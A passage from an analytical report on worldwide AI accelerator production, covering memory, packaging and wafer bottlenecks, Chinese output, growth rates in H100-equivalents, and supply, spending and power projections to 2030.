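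Some of that memory went into storage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that about $1 billion of this was HBM bought in the fourth quarter. That is 9% of the quarter's HBM market, so the accelerators that entered packaging used noticeably less than 97% of that market. The stockpiling suggests that Nvidia expected memory to be scarce, but it did not limit the number of chips made that quarter.

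Errors in the inputs also matter. For early 2025, many runs of the model have the four designers using more CoWoS wafers than TSMC could process. Annual figures are more reliable. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch's 187,000. Its 2025 estimate of 96,000 wafers for Broadcom was further from Epoch's 81,000 for Google's TPUs. The difference may include Broadcom's chips for other customers, and it would raise the four designers' share by only about two percentage points.

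Suppliers provide the better evidence of a bottleneck. TSMC repeatedly said in this period that its CoWoS packaging was sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron sold all the HBM they could make in 2025. Together with the high shares, this is strong evidence that packaging and memory limited accelerator production.

### Logic wafers become scarce

Logic wafers could still become harder to get, despite the low share used now. Epoch AI's 10% figure covers TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes together. Nvidia's Blackwell belongs to the older 5 nm generation, but Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 use the newer 3 nm process. Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices that 3 nm wafers made up 37% of the combined supply in 2025. If the four designers had placed all their orders on 3 nm, the same number of wafers would have taken 27% of the 3 nm supply.

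By September 2026, TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS packaging capacity was in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple held the largest allocations, and Amazon had recently obtained more 3 nm capacity.

TSMC's investments support this. It does not usually add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size, but 张 reports that TSMC is building new 3 nm factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. The first, in Taiwan, should begin production in the first half of 2027, and the Arizona factory in the third quarter of that year. A second Taiwanese factory and the one in Japan will follow in 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

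By late 2026, logic wafers had joined packaging and memory as a constraint on accelerator output. The wafer constraint is somewhat less strict, because TSMC can give accelerator designers wafers that would otherwise go into phones. Almost all CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already go to accelerators, so little can be diverted from other products.

### Export controls and Chinese production

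American export controls have wasted some of this capacity, at least temporarily. The 700,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 contained about 99 million GB of HBM, enough for roughly 340,000 B300s. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X chips made for the Chinese market, but reversed $360 million of the write-down after obtaining licences to sell some of them.

The controls also shifted memory from Chinese to American designers. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before restrictions on selling it to China took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month. Epoch AI finds that buyers other than the four US designers bought $2.65 billion of HBM that quarter and $0.94 billion the next.

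Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Most analysts put its 2024 production of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, though the Financial Times reported 200,000. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put total Ascend production at 200,000, while Bernstein estimated 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 (200,000 910Bs and 600,000 of the newer 910Cs), which is equivalent to about 530,000 H100s.

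The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had obtained many of its logic dies from TSMC before tighter controls cut off the supply, and it also relied on imported HBM. A 910B uses four HBM stacks and a 910C uses eight, so 800,000 Ascends, three-quarters of them 910Cs, would need 5.6 million stacks, fewer than Samsung shipped in December 2024 alone. Both figures could therefore be roughly right. The Commerce Department's lower figure may be the better guide to what China can make once its stocks of imported dies and memory run out and output depends on domestic memory and on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

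SMIC also makes chips for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, on a process similar to TSMC's older 7 nm. Epoch AI infers from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold about 25,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Each is about a quarter as powerful as an H100, so the 2025 total is less than 30,000 H100e.

The newest figures for 2026 are production plans. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s, and that Huawei intended to double its output of 910Cs from about 300,000 in 2025 to 600,000. Epoch thinks Huawei already made that many in 2025, so the plan may represent no growth.

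## World output, its growth rate and projections to 2030

World shipments, summed across designers, were about 13.6 million H100e in 2025, up from 5.0 million in 2024. Most of the numbers come from the quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, with three adjustments. First, the Trainium2 figures below include Epoch's later correction. Second, Amazon's older chips count as 200,000 units in 2024 instead of a million, because Epoch now puts them at less than half a percent of the computing power sold since 2023. Third, the January table stops in October 2025 for Nvidia and Google, so the last quarter of that year comes from Epoch's newer data on spending by chip. For example, buyers spent $32 billion on B300s that quarter, which at $43,000 each is about 745,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100e. The same calculation for every chip gives about 4.4 million H100e for the quarter.

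| Year | Units | H100e | H100e per chip | Growth in H100e | Designers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 million | 0.28 million | 0.32 | – | Nvidia, plus Google for part of the last quarter |
| 2023 | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 0.56 | 4.6x | Nvidia, Google |
| 2024 | 7.5 million | 5.0 million | 0.67 | 3.9x | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| 2025 | about 9.5 million | about 13.6 million | 1.4 | 2.7x | The same five |
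| 2026, Jan–Sep | – | 21–23 million (extrapolated) | – | about 2.5x | – |

The early growth factors are too high because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024. Combined production by Nvidia and Google grew 3.1x that year, compared with 3.9x for the full data. The 2025 factor covers the same five designers in both years and agrees with Epoch AI's own estimate of 2.7x. The 2025 total could be too low. If Epoch undercounted Blackwell chips all year by as much as Jensen Huang's disclosure suggests, the true total is nearer 15 million.

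The 2026 row is an extrapolation. The higher figure, 23 million H100e, is 2.5 times the 9.2 million that the five designers shipped in the first nine months of 2025. The lower figure is based on Li's estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. If that year ended in September 2026, the installed stock rose from about 16 million to 41 million H100e, and about 21 million of the increase came in 2026.

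### Fitting a growth rate

A growth rate based on two annual totals depends heavily on those two years. Epoch instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of every quarter's shipments:

ln(H100e shipped) = *a* + *b* × time in years

The growth factor is e^*b*, and it converts to a doubling time as follows:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

In January 2026, Epoch AI used this method to estimate growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, or a doubling every 7 months, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024.

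The two results are compatible because they cover different periods. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly shipments grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia was ramping up the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x multiplies output by 37.5, which averages 3.3x a year. The higher figure is a poor guide to the future because projecting from it means assuming that surges like the one in 2023 will keep recurring. The current pace is closer to the longer-term rate, as Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3x a year from 2019.

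Epoch's interval reflects only how far the quarterly figures scatter around the trend line. It leaves out errors in the estimates themselves, such as the overcount of Trainium2, and the effect of adding designers to the data partway through. Epoch judged that effect to be minimal because the missing designers made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. But their share of H100e in that period was a quarter in Epoch's January table, and is still about 15% in the corrected figures. Leaving them out hardly changes a slope fitted over several years in which output rose about fortyfold, though it does distort a comparison between 2023 and 2024.

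Growth may have slowed further since 2024. On the adjusted figures, shipments were 3.2 times those of a year earlier in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.3 times in the last quarter. Part of this drop is due to the timing of Blackwell, since no Blackwells shipped in the first three quarters of 2024 but 200,000 did in the last. Epoch AI also finds some evidence of slowing, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin.

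Rubin sales have since begun, which allows a rough test of whether Nvidia kept up with 2.5x annual growth. Nvidia shipped about 2.5 million H100e in the three months to October 2025. A year later, its Blackwells alone came to about 4 million H100e, or 1.6 times as much. To reach 2.5x, the 190,000 to 370,000 Rubins it sold that quarter would have had to supply another 2.3 million H100e. That is 6 to 12 H100e per Rubin, or 2.5 to 5 times the rating of a B300. Google's shipments through Broadcom had no such lull and grew 2.5x over the year to the third quarter.

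### More chips or faster chips

Growth came from different sources in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia and Google shipped 2.6 times as many accelerators in 2024 as in 2023, and the average chip was only 20% more powerful. In 2025 the five designers shipped about 27% more units than the year before, while the average chip became 2.1 times as powerful:

growth in H100e = growth in units × growth in H100e per chip = 1.27 × 2.1 = 2.7

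Performance per chip rose so much in 2025 for two reasons. First, weak chips made up a smaller share of the total: Nvidia sold almost a million H20s in 2024 and about half as many in 2025, and Google stopped making the small TPU v5e. Second, a Blackwell holds two large logic dies where an H100 holds one. Some of the gain per chip therefore comes from putting more silicon in each package, which uses more of the scarce packaging capacity.

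Neither effect can repeat at the same strength every year. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown roughly 1.6x a year since 2015. At that rate, 2.5x annual growth in computing power would require about 56% more chips each year, twice the percentage increase in 2025.

Growth can also be divided into higher spending and more computing power per dollar. Chip purchases in the table in Epoch AI's price-performance study total $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Spending tripled in 2024 but rose only 63% in 2025. The computing power purchased grew faster than spending that year because a dollar bought about 65% more H100e than in 2024.

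Epoch puts that improvement at 91% because it measures performance differently, as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. A B300 counts as nearly four H100s on that measure, apparently because of its speed at 4-bit arithmetic, but as 2.5 on 8-bit performance. Epoch's estimate that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 uses the same measure, so growth in H100e per dollar is probably somewhat slower.

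### Capacity for running agents

The choice of measure matters even more for inference. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x (doubling every 5.5 months) in the same year that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6x (doubling every 8.7 months).

The measures diverge because the speed of generating text is often limited by how fast data can be moved. For each new token (a word or part of a word), the chips must read the model's parameters and stored data about all the text so far from memory. An agent working through a long task accumulates a lot of this stored data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore includes memory and the links between chips in its index. Both have improved quickly. The B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, and most Blackwell chips sit in racks where 72 of them are wired closely together.

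Agentic capacity grew by 3.6 units for every unit in place at the start of the year, while 8-bit capacity grew by only 1.6. The chips added that year therefore had about 2.3 times (3.6 ÷ 1.6) as much agentic capacity per H100e as the existing stock. This ratio applies only to the workload that Li modelled. Training a large model depends more on arithmetic, so H100e remains the better measure for training.

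### Three paths to 2030

Small differences in annual growth lead to large differences in output over five years. The table starts from a round 10 million H100e in 2025 and from the 13.6 million estimated above. The other columns give rough calculations, explained below, of what each path would require in 2030.

| Annual growth | 2030 output from 10 million H100e | 2030 output from 13.6 million | Chip spending in 2030 (2025 dollars) | CoWoS wafers per month | New data-centre power in 2030 |
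|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 76 million | 103 million | $0.2–0.4 trillion | 110,000 | 20 GW |
| 2x | 320 million | 435 million | $0.9–1.6 trillion | 460,000 | 90 GW |
| 2.5x | 980 million | 1.3 billion | $2.6–4.8 trillion | 1.4 million | 270 GW |

Packaging is the easiest to check against firm plans. TSMC's reported expansion would increase the number of CoWoS wafers about 1.85x in 2026 and, if it reaches 200,000 a month, another 1.65x in 2027. For output to grow 2.5x each year, the computing power from each wafer would have to rise 35% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. It rose by only about 30% in 2025, because Blackwell's larger packages offset much of the gain in power per chip. Another 30% each year would give growth of 2.4x in 2026 and 2.1x in 2027. If TSMC reaches the 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month that some suppliers hope for, growth in 2027 could also come close to 2.5x.

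The wafer column assumes that 30% gains continue to 2030. If they do, the 1.5x path would need fewer wafers per month than TSMC can process at the end of 2026. Growth that slow would mean something other than packaging had become the limit.

### Published projections against output so far

The best-known projection of chip supply, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch, 2024), estimates that by 2030 a single developer could devote about 100 million H100e to one training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. It assumes that GPU production will grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Packaging has so far grown at about the top of that range. TSMC's yearly packaging capacity, measured in wafers, roughly doubled in 2025 and is nearly doubling again in 2026. On the 1.5x path, 100 million H100e would be about a third of the world's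 stock at the end of 2030, a large share for one training run. On the 2x path, it would be less than an eighth.

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, put the world stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025, close to the 9.2 million given by the figures above. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25x a year, to 100 million by December 2027. Growth has been faster than that so far. The forecast implies 18 million by the end of 2025, when the actual stock was about 20 million. If output grows 2.5x in 2026, adding 34 million, only 46 million more would be needed in 2027 to reach Dean's total. Output growth would have to fall to about 1.35x that year, well below what TSMC's plans allow.

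*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated the growth of the largest single system. If past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Its projected speed is equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The largest known site today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Reaching 20 million by mid-2030 would then require growth of about 2x a year. That seems feasible, though Hyperion already represents a slowdown, because the record for a single data centre has doubled every 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Another company could build something larger that Epoch does not yet know about.

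### Money, electricity and factories

The spending column in the table shows the growth in output divided by the growth in performance per dollar. The lower figures use Epoch AI's recent rate of 49% a year. The higher figures use the longer trend in Epoch AI's overview, in which performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or fourfold by 2030. The higher figures may be more accurate, because the 49% partly reflects 4-bit arithmetic and one very successful chip generation.

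At 2.5x a year, even the lower figure is $2.6 trillion for chips, excluding servers, buildings and power supplies. All AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The large cloud companies have less room to increase it than they had in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and Epoch projected in June that the combined spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they must borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings to keep expanding. They can do this for some years if investors expect AI revenue to catch up. But even the 2x path would raise yearly chip purchases to between five and eight times their 2025 level by 2030, and the 2.5x path to between 13 and 24 times.

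Electricity looks like a tighter constraint. The chips shipped in 2025 have a combined maximum power draw of about 7.5 GW, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice the power of the chips inside it, so that year's output needed about 15 GW. The projections in the table are based on computing power per watt improving by 40% a year, Epoch AI's figure for leading chips. This rate may be too high, since a B300 uses only about 20% less power per H100e than the H100, which came out almost three years earlier.

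The property company JLL expects the world's data-centre capacity to rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030 (EconoTimes, *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*, 2026). The new power needed from 2026 to 2030 totals 93 GW on the 1.5x path, about 250 GW at 2x and almost 600 GW at 2.5x. The 97 GW increase that JLL forecasts would therefore cover only the slowest path, even if every new data centre were for AI. The International Energy Agency similarly expects the power demand of AI data centres to double by 2030, with generation and grids barely keeping up (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026).

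These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the factories' plans. If output grows 2.5x in 2026, that year's chips will need around 27 GW, while JLL's forecast averages about 20 GW a year for data centres of every kind. Either the power forecasts are too low or a growing share of accelerators will sit in warehouses. For the next year or two, it seems more likely that the forecasts are too low. Buyers who have paid $40,000 for a chip have a strong reason to pay extra for electricity, for instance by installing their own gas turbines, and a forecast based on grid connections could easily miss this. On the faster growth paths, the gap by 2029 or 2030 is too large for such measures to close without a huge expansion in power generation. Buyers with unused chips would then order fewer new ones, and electricity would start to limit production as well as installation.

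Factories take years to build, so the supply of chips for 2027 is already largely settled. Suppliers can still respond within a year by ordering more packaging machines or converting older lines, but a new memory factory approved now will mainly affect output at the end of the decade. If the memory shortage lasts as long as SK Hynix expects, 2.5x growth will be hard to sustain even with enough money and power.

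The main reason to expect continued growth is demand. Emberson and Sevilla, in work summarised in *The Epoch Brief*, find that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If this continues, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power that raises the price of the most capable models, especially for agents with long contexts. Higher prices would help pay for more chips, but they would also encourage developers to serve smaller models and use chips more efficiently, which would meet part of the demand without new hardware.

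Output will probably grow 2x to 2.5x a year in 2026 and 2027, because the packaging capacity is on order and customers have committed to buying the memory. After that, growth is more likely to slow towards 2x or below than to stay at 2.5x for another three years. Output of 200 million to 400 million H100e in 2030 would fit a gradual slowdown. A billion H100e would require chip spending 10 to 18 times the 2025 level and more new electricity in a single year than JLL expects for all data centres over the rest of the decade.
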